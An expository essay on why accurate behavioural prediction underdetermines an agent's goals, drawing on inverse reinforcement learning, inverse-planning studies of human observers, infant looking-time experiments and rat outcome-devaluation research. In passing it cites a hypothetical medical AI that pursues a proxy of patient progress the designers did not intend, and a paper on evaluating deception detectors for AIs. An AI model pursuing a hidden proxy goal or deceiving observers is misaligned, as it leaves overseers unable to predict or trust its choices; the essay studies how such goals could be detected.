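# Why accurate prediction is weak evidence for the goals attributed to an agent

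## What a goal-based model is and what a good fit can show

A goal-based model predicts what an agent will do from assumptions about what the agent wants, what it believes about its surroundings, and how it turns wants and beliefs into action. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Psychologists build such models to study how people read one another's intentions, economists to work out preferences from purchases, and computer scientists to train machines from human demonstrations or to forecast what a program will do next. The models often predict well, but accurate prediction is not enough to show that a model has found the agent's goal, because a different goal may predict the same actions equally well.

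### The parts of the model

A mouse enters a straight corridor at its midpoint, with cheese at the right end. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The *actions* are the moves the agent can make, here left or right. The *dynamics* are the rules by which actions change the state. For example, a step to the right brings the mouse nearer the right end, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. A *reward function* represents the goal by giving every state and action a number, perhaps 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for everything else. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

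The remaining part, the *planner*, is easy to overlook. It is the assumed procedure that turns a goal and a set of beliefs into a policy. A perfect planner works out which action leads to the most reward in the long run, usually counting later reward for a little less than immediate reward, and takes that action every time. No real mouse is so tidy. A model with a perfect planner gives probability zero to any slip, so one wrong turn would refute it whatever goal it assumed. Modellers therefore usually allow for some noise, and a common way to do so is the softmax rule:

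probability of action *a* in state *s* = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ) ÷ the sum of exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)/σ) over all available actions *b*

*Q*(*s*, *a*), the value of the action, is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted reward the agent can expect afterwards. σ sets the amount of noise. The odds of the agent choosing one action over another equal *e* raised to the difference in their values divided by σ. If going right is worth 2.94 more than going left and σ is 1, the odds are 19 to 1, so the mouse goes right with probability 0.95. Halving σ squares the odds, to 361 to 1. As σ shrinks towards zero, the rule approaches the perfect planner, and as σ grows, it approaches choosing at random.

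*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, describes two different justifications for this formula. In the economists' version, the agent always takes its best option but responds to passing influences that the observer cannot see, so its choices only look random. In the machine-learning version, the agent values randomness itself. Both versions give the same choice probabilities, so one policy is consistent with two accounts of what goes on inside the agent, even before the question of its goal comes up.

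### From behaviour back to a goal

In *inverse planning*, an observer uses the model in reverse, working from an agent's actions to the goal that would have made them sensible. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) does this computationally, taking a record of an agent's states and actions and returning a reward function. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which estimates what travellers care about in a route. Recommendations based on it improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

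In a smaller case, the observer has a short list of candidate goals. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one policy for each candidate from demonstrations, then scores an unfinished path under every policy to find the goal that makes the path most probable. It uses demonstrations because most earlier methods assumed that the agent acts optimally, and under that assumption an agent with steady biases can appear to be pursuing a different goal. Other systems still assume that the agent is nearly rational. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), for instance, simulates agents that follow a noisy version of the shortest path to their goal, and acknowledges that strongly irrational routes would no longer indicate intention. Even when the agent is assumed to be nearly rational, the early part of a path fits several combinations of desire, belief and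 goal.

### Old data, new data and new situations

*Predictive fit* is how much probability a model gives to the actions the agent takes. The product of those probabilities is the model's *likelihood*. If a model gave probability 0.95 to each of 20 choices, its likelihood is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 0.36. For 200 such choices it is about 1 in 28,500, although the model predicts each choice equally well. We therefore can't tell much about whether a model is good from its likelihood alone.

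The easiest test for a model is to fit the data used to build it, since a model with enough adjustable numbers can match whatever happened. Fresh data from the same situations are harder to match. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues applied IRL to taxi drivers' routes in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths in a held-back sample. Memorising old trips could not easily achieve that. But the held-back trips ran through the same city. A driver who wants the fastest route and one who likes main roads may take the same route on nearly every journey until something changes, such as a bridge closing.

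Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, distinguish testing a model's predictions in a changed situation from ordinary cross-validation. Both methods start by estimating the model's parameters on one set of data. Cross-validation then tests the model on a new sample from the same experimental design, whereas their generalization criterion tests it on a new design. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* applies this idea to eight models of how people learn to choose. Participants played two gambling games, and the researchers used each person's parameters from one game, unchanged, to predict that person's choices in the other.

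People most want to use an inferred goal when the situation changes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, at rates that have varied little, so past data could not directly show what a tax cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what the same owners would do under other rates. Unlike a forecast for next year under the same tax, this kind of forecast depends on getting the preferences right.

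Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to give patients the best chance of a good outcome. The observer knows this goal and how patients fare under each treatment. Two causal models that the AI might be using both match every recorded probability exactly, but they differ when patients also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one model, A then succeeds with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2. Under the other, A succeeds with probability 0.4 and B with 0.8. The observer cannot tell from the records which treatment the AI will pick. Bellot and colleagues also prove that in other cases past behaviour rules out some decisions in the new conditions.

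### Why a shared success favours no goal

Suppose the cheese in the corridor has been at the right end on every run. The mouse might want cheese, it might want to reach the right end whether or not cheese is there, or it might like moving right. Under each of these hypotheses, the probability that the mouse will go right is 0.95.

The mouse goes right 20 times out of 20. Each hypothesis now has a likelihood of about 0.36, and the ratio between any two of them is exactly 1, so the runs give the observer no reason to prefer one of the three over another. They are strong evidence against a mouse that chooses at random, which would produce this record about once in a million times. The data favour each of the three hypotheses over the random mouse by roughly 376,000 to 1. Another thousand runs of the same kind would leave the ratios between the three at 1, and so would an occasional wrong turn,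 because it would lower all three likelihoods by the same factor.

Next the experimenter puts the cheese at the left end, in plain view, and the mouse goes left. The probability of this was 0.95 under "wants cheese" and 0.05 under each of the other two hypotheses, so this one run favours cheese over each rival by 19 to 1. (Had the mouse gone right, the ratio would have been 19 to 1 the other way.) An observer who started with the three equally plausible should now put about 90% on cheese and a little under 5% on each of the others. Those two remain tied because they again predicted the same thing. To separate them, the experimenter needs another *discriminating test*, a situation for which the rival hypotheses predict different behaviour. For example, the experimenter could extend the corridor beyond the old right end and start the mouse at that spot. The mouse should stay if it is attached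 to the spot and run on if it likes moving right.

The rule here is the law of likelihood, on which evidence favours one hypothesis over another to the degree that the first made the evidence more probable, so only the ratio of the two probabilities counts. James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, describes two experiments where, on every hypothesis under discussion, one result is a thousand times more probable than the other. The two results are equally strong evidence because the factor of a thousand cancels. Hawthorne notes that the classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects the law, but this hardly matters for the 20 runs, because no statistical method can separate hypotheses that agree on the probability of every possible outcome.

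Most people would still bet on cheese after the 20 runs, and reasonably so, because of what they already know about mice. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares animals with language models: feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are fair guesses at an animal's motive in most situations, but an observer is often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. An observer with little background knowledge of an agent has to infer its goals from its behaviour alone.

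Psychologists have faced a version of this problem when testing their own theories. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue that researchers are mistaken to trust a theory with adjustable parameters on the grounds that it fits the data closely. A good fit doesn't show how many possible outcomes the theory rules out, how firmly the data exclude those outcomes, or whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory. They also write that they know of no theory supported mainly by good fits that has led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe proposed six counterexamples in response, three of them from outside psychology, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler count those three as good practice because it was clear what the theories ruled out and the data could easily have contradicted them.

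That seems right, but it isn't enough to choose between goals. In the corridor, a mouse that kept going left would have counted against all three hypotheses. Each passed a test it could have failed, but the observer still cannot choose between them because they would have failed it together. To tell the goals apart, the observer needs a test in which some possible outcome would count against one hypothesis and not against its rivals.

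### How a wrong goal can fit

In the corridor example, the goal "wants cheese" does not by itself give a probability of a left turn. To get 0.95, we must also assume what the mouse believes about the cheese and how reliably it acts on that belief. The data therefore test the goal, beliefs and planner together, and the combination can fit the data even if the goal is wrong. This can happen in three ways.

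Different reward functions can produce the same policy. Goals are *observationally equivalent* when they predict the same behaviour in the situations observed. Some reward functions are equivalent in every state of an environment, as long as its dynamics stay the same. For example, a modeller can add a bonus for approaching a place and a matching penalty for leaving it without changing the agent's choices. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish between equivalent goals. This is a problem of *identification*, the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one goal.

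A goal-based model with the wrong goal can still fit an agent's behaviour if its assumptions about the agent's beliefs or planning are also wrong. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese to the right end without the mouse seeing, and the mouse runs left. An observer who assumes that the mouse knows where the cheese is will conclude that it dislikes cheese, while one who assumes that its belief is out of date will conclude that it likes cheese. Both explanations can fit the run equally well. Mistakes about planning ability have the same effect. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, told a language model to steer through a grid to a goal square and found that it made more wrong moves as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. An observer who assumed that it planned flawlessly would have to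 explain those moves by some other goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify a goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent maximises its reward perfectly and that the observer can design the environments. They doubt that these assumptions hold for language-model agents.

Two goals can also coincide in every observed situation, as cheese and the right end did for 20 runs, but differ in others. When one of them is the intended goal, the other is called a *proxy goal*. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI pursues its own notion of the patient's progress instead of the health marker that its designers record, and the two usually agree. Bellot and colleagues show that if the observer can assume nothing about how closely they agree, the records put no limit on which treatment the AI would prefer in new conditions.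 Unlike equivalent reward functions, a proxy goal and the intended goal can be told apart if the observer finds a situation where they call for different actions. For the mouse, that meant moving the cheese, but an observer who has never thought of "wants the right end" has no particular reason to move it.

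## People judging the goals of animated figures

Psychologists often study how people read goals from behaviour by showing them simple animations of a moving dot or triangle and asking what it is after. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used such animations to test whether viewers' guesses follow the logic of inverse planning. Viewers watched small circles move through a maze. The researchers told them that the circles were intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three spots marked A, B and C, and that the aliens could pass through gaps in walls but not through the walls themselves.

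### From a path to a goal

The calculation starts with a *prior*, the probability that the observer gives each goal before the alien moves. The planner comes next. Every move costs the alien something until it arrives, in proportion to the distance, and the softmax rule turns these costs into the likelihood of the path under each goal. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each goal once the observer has seen the path:

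P(goal | path, maze) ∝ P(path | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

Suppose A is at the upper right of the maze and B at the lower right, behind a wall with a gap in it. The alien can step up, to go round the wall, or straight on, towards the gap. Stepping up is better by one unit if it wants A, and going straight on is better by one unit if it wants B. Baker and colleagues describe the noise with β, which is 1 divided by σ, so a higher β means fewer slips. With β at 2, the alien takes the better step with probability 0.88. If it steps up, an observer who began at even odds should now put 88% on A. With β at 0.5, the same step would justify only 62%, because a noisier alien takes the worse step more often.

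None of this settles what kinds of goal the observer should consider. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down a street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the place she always had in mind, may have changed her mind, or may have finished an errand and moved on to her next goal.

The researchers built a model for each explanation. In the fixed-goal model, the agent has one destination, and every detour counts as noise. In the changing-goal model, the agent can switch destination after any step, and in the subgoal model it can make one stop on the way. All three models have the same planner and differ only in their priors. The researchers also added a simpler alternative, a motion heuristic that uses only the latest step and picks whichever goal the agent has just moved towards.

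### Where the four models agreed

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips that paused partway along a path and rated how likely each of the three goals was. In the second, another 16 people saw whole paths and rated how likely the alien was to have had each goal at an earlier, marked point. In the third, 23 people watched one or more complete journeys by the same alien, then judged whether it would take a direct route from a new starting place or one that passed through a possible stopping point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings, on clips not used to fit the model.

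| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well as the best model, although it does not use the earlier path. All four models made similar predictions on most clips. For example, when an alien walks straight towards A, every model identifies A as its likely goal.

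The clips that separated the models came from mazes with a gap in the wall. In these, the alien had gone round the wall, and its latest step was equally consistent with heading for A or B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien bound for B could have used the gap. The heuristic did not use that evidence and gave A and B nearly equal probability. In some clips the next step then headed clearly for B, and people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability. Only the changing-goal model matched people in both cases. These few clips accounted for all of the heuristic's large errors and most of the large errors of the fixed-goal and subgoal models. Without them, several models would have fitted well, and the researchers would have had little basis for choosing between them.

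The third experiment reversed the ranking. Under the changing-goal model, a stop on the way is a change of goal, so the model predicts more changes at random places. It therefore poorly predicts the movements of an alien that visits the same spot on every trip.

But a long enough list of subgoals can reproduce any path exactly. The Bayesian calculation therefore gives complicated goals a lower prior, so it favours a subgoal only if that subgoal makes the path much more probable. People showed the same pattern in their judgements. They inferred a subgoal when the alien went well out of its way, and did so with more confidence when it passed through the same point from several starting places. They did not infer one when a wall explained the bend in the path.

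### Hidden food trucks

The aliens' mazes were in full view, so the models did not need to include beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs, using a story about a hungry student. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to a campus that has two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from his office door. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, turns back and eats Korean. Viewers conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck is not in the scene.

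The full model infers the student's beliefs and desires together, assuming that he believes what he sees, plans sensibly and would rather not walk further than he must. The researchers compared it with two simpler versions. One assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are, so it could not represent his mistake about the far spot. The other left out the effort of walking, so it could not weigh a detour against the student's desire for a particular truck. A third alternative mapped features of the movement directly onto ratings, without representing mental states.

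In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs. In the second, 176 people knew the agent's order of preference and had to work out from his path where three unseen food carts stood. The correlations with their average ratings were:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of unseen carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| No false beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
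| No cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion features only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion features did as well as the full model on beliefs, so a study that asked only about beliefs would have given little reason to prefer either. The questions about desires and unseen carts distinguished the two. The researchers also had to fit the motion model's weights to people's ratings, using 10 weights for the first experiment and 48 for the second.

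The 0.91 correlation for desires is less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects differences between seven types of scenario rather than 73 separate successes. One type, for example, is "checks the far spot, then comes back". Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the full model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no remaining correlation with people's desire ratings (0.07). They also left five further scenarios out of the analysis because these did not fit the assumption of a rational agent, although these scenarios would have tested that assumption most severely.

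### Predicting observers and being right about agents

Every correlation so far compares a model's output with viewers' judgments. A high correlation shows that the model predicts what viewers say about an agent, but the viewers could all be wrong about the agent, and then the model would be wrong too.

An animated alien is a circle on a screen and has no goals, so it is hard to say what would make a judgment about its goal correct. The closest thing to a fact about its goal is the script, in which the researchers chose a destination for each path and decided whether the alien would go round the wall or through the gap. In one clip of the 2009 study, they scripted the alien to go to B by the long way round, although the gap was open. Viewers gave B a low probability at first and switched to it only when the alien turned that way. The changing-goal model did the same, explaining the path as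 a change of goal. The script included no such change, so the model agreed closely with people on this clip by making the same mistake.

Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable the aliens' paths were under each model, without using viewers' judgments. In the first experiment, the motion heuristic came last on this measure, slightly behind the fixed-goal model, although it had come second at predicting viewers' judgments. The researchers drew the paths themselves, but the result still shows that a model can rank well at predicting what viewers say about an agent and poorly at predicting the agent's path.

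The food-truck study raises the same possibility for real people. Its discussion suggests that humans may move through space efficiently when getting food, in which case observers who assume efficiency will tend to be right. In other domains, people may plan badly while observers still assume they plan well. A rational-planner model would then predict the observers' judgments well without accurately describing how the people they watched plan.

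Researchers can check whether an inferred goal is correct only if they know the agent's actual goal. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) used programs that searched a maze for one of three gems behind locked doors. Each key worked only once, so an agent that wasted one could fail permanently. The researchers compared their own model, which assumes that the agent plans only a limited way ahead, with a standard model, which assumes that it plans fully but acts with some noise. On ten routes, many of them clumsy or failed, the limited-planning model's correlation with the judgements of eight people was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard model.

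The researchers separately tested how accurately the models identified the agent's goal, using a larger set of routes. A quarter of the way along, the limited-planning model ranked the true gem first in 74% of cases and the standard model in 44%. Three quarters of the way along, the figures were 74% and 80%, so the standard model was then slightly more accurate, even though it resembled human observers much less. It did have an unfair advantage, because the researchers had let it use the complete routes in advance to prepare its calculations.

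*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) allows a similar check on beliefs, using simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians choose among 24 places, some of which they wrongly believe to be closed, and a neural network learns to infer their beliefs, preferences and destinations from their paths. Removing the part of the network that represents beliefs changed its accuracy about destinations by less than one percentage point. The full network was poor at identifying false beliefs, scoring 33 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented ones. Its success at predicting destinations was therefore no evidence that it had inferred the beliefs correctly. The belief component did have some influence, since marking a pedestrian's destination as closed in it made the network predict that destination less often.

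### Cheaper ways to guess

Full inverse planning is a lot of work, since the observer has to consider every sensible plan for every goal. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, proposed that people consider only the few plans that are easiest to foresee. They describe a robot collecting parts for either an orange or a green key. In one layout, the robot's path is longer than the shortest route to the orange key, so a perfectly rational robot taking it must want the green one. They still expected many viewers to say orange, because completing the orange key is the obvious next thing for the robot to do from its current position.

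Their experiment used nine tasks in which an agent gathers coloured shapes to assemble a product. They arranged the shapes and the path so that full inverse planning and their model favoured different products. Ratings from 47 adults correlated at 0.92 with their model and 0.77 with full inverse planning. Full inverse planning tended to match the ratings less well when the agent had more kinds of part left to collect, and so more possible plans, although it matched some individual participants better than their model did. If the agent always takes the shortest route, full inverse planning is the better guide to what the agent is making, even though their model better describes how most of these viewers judged it.

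All of these studies gave viewers a short list of goals or a small set of places. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) gave participants no list. Participants watched someone stack lettered blocks and typed in guesses at the word, which could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell. Each scenario had between 145 and 807 candidates. An obvious shortcut is to complete whatever the last few blocks seem to be spelling. The researchers compared this shortcut with exact inverse planning over all the candidates, and with a hybrid that uses the shortcut to propose words and inverse planning to discard those that no longer make sense.

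They designed one set of scenarios, called "irrational alternatives", to mislead the shortcut. Suppose the tower reads INK, which suggests "pink", and someone then puts a T on top of the P. The tower still reads INK, so the shortcut still suggests "pink", but someone who wanted to spell "pink" would be unlikely to cover the P. In these scenarios, both people and the hybrid identified the true word considerably more accurately than the shortcut did. This is good evidence that people consider whether an action makes sense, rather than merely completing patterns.

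The models' overall scores are closer. Each score measures the overlap between a model's guesses and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The hybrid's best score was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and at most 0.32 for the shortcut. Two random halves of the human sample overlapped by only 0.44, so no model could have been expected to score much higher than that.

The hybrid was most like people when it tracked just two guesses at a time, and it then gave the true word an average probability of 0.15. With ten guesses, it was a little less like people and a little more accurate, at 0.18. Here too, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have chosen a different version of the model if they had wanted the most accurate one.

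### Infants and two toys

Infants cannot rate goals on a scale, but they look longer at events they do not expect. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward used this to separate two goals an observer could attribute to someone reaching for a toy. An infant watches an actor reach repeatedly for one of two toys, say a bear on the left, until the infant loses interest. These reaches fit "wants the bear" and "wants whatever is on the left" equally well. The experimenter then swaps the toys. On some trials the actor reaches left again, now for the other toy, and on others she reaches right for the bear.

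Infants looked longer when the actor reached for the new toy in the old place. This suggests that they expected her to reach for the bear in its new place. Infants who were merely attracted by unfamiliar movements would have looked longer at the reach to the right, because its path was new. Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) describe later versions in which the agent picks the object up or moves its whole body towards it. In the same test, three-month-olds look equally at both events, and the expectation appears to develop between about three and five months.

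The swap is a discriminating test, like moving the cheese in the corridor, but it shows which goal the infant attributes to the actor. The actor is following an experimental procedure and may not have that goal.

It also doesn't rule out other goals. An actor who follows the bear may want that particular bear or any toy of the same kind. *Will any doll do?* (Spaepen and Spelke, 2007) reports six experiments on this question with 12-month-olds. The goal may also be something other than the object the actor touches. When an actor opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants take the toy to be the goal, but younger infants do not, according to research reviewed in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023).

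The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) turned experiments like these into a test for machines. It shows a program eight short animations of an agent, then an ending, and the program must judge whether the ending is plausible given what came before. One set of tasks checks whether the program predicts that an agent will keep seeking the same object, and another checks whether it allows for different agents having different preferences. Others concern efficient movement, goals that are out of reach, and actions that are only a means to something else.

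The deep-learning models that the benchmark's creators tested did not show infant-like reasoning. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) used a form of inverse planning that learns each agent's preferences and efficiency from the eight animations, and its accuracy was nearly perfect on most of the tasks. The benchmark's creators decided which endings were plausible using expectations about agents that they took from research on infants, so a high score means that a program's predictions match those expectations.

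## Rats pressing a lever for food

When a hungry rat presses a lever, food drops into a tray, and after some training the rat presses steadily. It may want the food and have learned that pressing produces it. Or it may press out of habit, because food has followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever is enough to set off a press, whatever the press leads to. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on wanting the outcome and on knowing that the action brings it about. A habit is a policy with no reward function or planner behind it. Both explanations predict the same presses during training.

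Edward Thorndike's 1911 law of effect held that reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. On that view, the rat doesn't need to know what pressing the lever achieves. Edward Tolman argued in 1932 that the rat expects the food. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) recounts that the dispute made little progress for decades because nobody had an experiment that could settle it.

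### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unattractive and watched whether the rats still pressed. Psychologists call this method *outcome devaluation*.

In training, hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type regardless of what they did. According to Nelson, they earned 100 rewards, 50 at one per press and 50 at about one per nine presses.

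Next, the researchers gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by making it ill after it ate that food. For the experimental group this was the food from the lever, and for the control group it was the free food. This stage involved no pressing, because illness just after a press might have punished the press itself and so weakened even a pure habit. Rats in both groups knew both foods and had been ill, so a general loss of appetite or a dislike of the chamber could not explain a difference between the groups.

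Finally the rats went back to the lever, and this time pressing produced nothing. It may seem odd to withhold the food in a test of whether the rat wants it. But suppose the food still came. A rat with a pure habit would press, get something that now disgusted it, and press less from then on. A rat that had wanted the food would also press less, so a decline would favour neither explanation. When no food comes, the rat has to rely on what it already knows, which is that the lever gives this food and that this food is now nasty. It learned those two things on separate occasions and has never had a press followed by nasty food. A goal-directed rat can put them together. A rat with a habit can't, and should press as much as the controls do. (Pressing dies away in any rat when food stops coming, which is why the comparison is between groups.)

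In two experiments, Adams and Dickinson found that rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the controls. The rats received the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in the other. Afterwards, Adams and Dickinson reintroduced the food and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Without that check, the difference in pressing might have been due to a stronger aversion in the experimental group.

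The rats that had been made averse to the food still pressed the lever sometimes. Dickinson has speculated that these remaining presses were habitual. If so, each explanation was right about some of the presses.

### More training, less sensitivity

An earlier experiment by Adams had a different result. His rats trained for five days, mostly on a schedule that delivered food at intervals of about a minute. After devaluation, they pressed as much as the controls when pressing produced no food. When they could earn the food again, they pressed less than the controls, so they had acquired the aversion. If Adams had tested them only with food, he would have concluded that their pressing was goal-directed.

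In 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Nelson reports that rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less once the food was spoiled, while rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls. This suggests that repetition forms a habit, but exposure to the food seems to matter too. In another of Adams's experiments, one group earned 100 rewards by pressing and ate several hundred more that arrived free while the levers were withdrawn. These rats had practised no more than the 100-reward group, yet spoiling the food did not reduce their pressing.

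The rule for earning food also affects whether rats are sensitive to devaluation, meaning that they press less once the food has lost its value. On a *ratio schedule*, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an *interval schedule*, a press produces food only after a certain time has passed, so extra presses earn little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that after the same modest amount of training, rats on ratio schedules were sensitive to devaluation and rats on interval schedules were not. They ruled out differences in how often a press produced food, and in the time between rewards, by matching extra groups on each.

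Other researchers have given rats long training without producing habits. In 1985 Colwill and Rescorla trained rats to make two responses for the same reward, one far more often than the other, and a third response for a different reward. Devaluing the shared reward reduced both responses equally, and in a later study the more practised response was more sensitive to devaluation. Dickinson and colleagues replied that a rat with several responses and rewards keeps noticing how its actions relate to its rewards. If so, overtraining would produce habits only in rats with one lever and one food, the setup Adams had used. But *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022) reports that rats trained for at least 100 sessions still pressed less for alcohol if they had drunk some beforehand. Some rats became less sensitive over time and others more.

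Whether an animal appears to want the food can also depend on which of its behaviours an observer watches. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), devaluing the food no longer affected mice's lever pressing after long training, but it still reduced their licking and their checks of the food tray.

### People and snacks

Tricomi and colleagues reported the overtraining effect in humans in 2009. Thirty-one people pressed keys to earn two snacks, some for one day and others for three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

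*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to repeat this result. In one experiment, people pressed foot pedals to avoid shocks to their wrists, and the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one side after either 6 or 99 training trials. Two other experiments closely copied Tricomi's task. In one, the short-training group averaged about 1,900 presses and the long-training group about 8,600, yet both reduced their pressing for the unwanted snack to a similar degree.

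Two later teams, led by Pool and by Gera, also found no effect of training. But most people in both groups hardly changed their pressing, and the teams concluded that one day of the task is enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew they wouldn't have to eat it on the spot, so they might have been saving it for later. They might also have thought that winning more snacks meant performing better.

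To test this, the researchers replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it a loss. Of 107 students, 71 now cut their pressing for it sharply, and many of the other 36 cut it somewhat. Sharp cuts were more common after longer training, the opposite of what the habit account predicts. They were made by 40 of the 52 students with three days' practice, compared with 31 of the 55 with one day. Students who still rated the devalued outcome fairly highly also changed their pressing less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two older datasets and found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 between the drop in a snack's appeal and the drop in pressing. These correlations are weak, so a lingering appetite probably accounts for only part of the persistence.

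Even so, this is the mistake of inferring the wrong goal, and it occurs in a test designed to prevent it. An experimenter who assumes that a full person has no use for popcorn will misread a wish to eat popcorn tomorrow as a habit.

People may also have habits that an unhurried test does not reveal, because they have time to override them. In work by Hardwick and colleagues, participants learned which key to press for each of four symbols, then had to change their response to two of them. Those with four days' practice made more of the old responses than those with one, but only when they had very little time to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) also found that extra practice biased people towards the old behaviour when they responded within about a second, but the bias had mostly gone by two and a half to three seconds.

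### Belief and desire

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a standard they proposed in 1990 for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must be sensitive to whether it produces the outcome, which is evidence of a belief about what the action does. It must also be sensitive to the outcome's current value to the animal, which is evidence of a desire.

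Devaluation tests for the desire. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes what the action does, for instance with an *omission schedule*, in which the action cancels or delays the reward. Nelson describes a 1998 study by Dickinson and colleagues in which rats pressed two levers for pellets. The researchers then began delivering sugar solution as well, which was delayed whenever a rat pressed one of the levers. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever pressed the delaying lever less, while rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both.

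A pigeon described by Heyes and Dickinson did worse. It had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, and it pecked at the signal each time. The experimenters then made any peck cancel the food. The signal stopped predicting food, and after a while the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, so the pigeon resumed pecking and lost the food again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The pecking seems to have depended on the signal's connection with food rather than on the goal of getting food, which an observer would naturally have attributed to the bird. A bird that wanted food and understood what its pecks did would have held back.

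Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the requirement about the link between action and outcome is too strict, since an animal might act on states resembling beliefs and desires without being able to learn what causes what. He would count behaviour as goal-directed when it is too flexible and intelligent-seeming to explain feasibly in any other way. But he also describes *Portia* spiders, which scan the terrain and then take detours to reach prey they can no longer see. Experiments show that they steer by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their view, although they look as if they are planning. Before those experiments, the spiders would have met his looser standard, which is a good reason to keep the stricter one where an experimenter can apply it.

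Failing a test is harder to interpret than passing one. Heyes and Dickinson accept that when an animal's behaviour doesn't change, the animal may lack the relevant belief or desire, or the experimenter may have altered the wrong thing. In their example, rats learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. Making the rats thirsty should change how much they want the solution, but their behaviour changed only if they had already tasted it while thirsty. *Stimulus control of habits* also notes that researchers have no agreed test that detects a habit directly, so "habit" often just means that no sign of a goal was found.

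### What the food is to the rat

A rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food shows that something about the food mattered to it, but not what. It might now expect the food to taste disgusting, or expect to be ill after eating it, and either would reduce its pressing. Okasha argues more broadly that a system's behavior leaves its goal heavily underdetermined, and that it is better to look for a representation of the goal inside the system.

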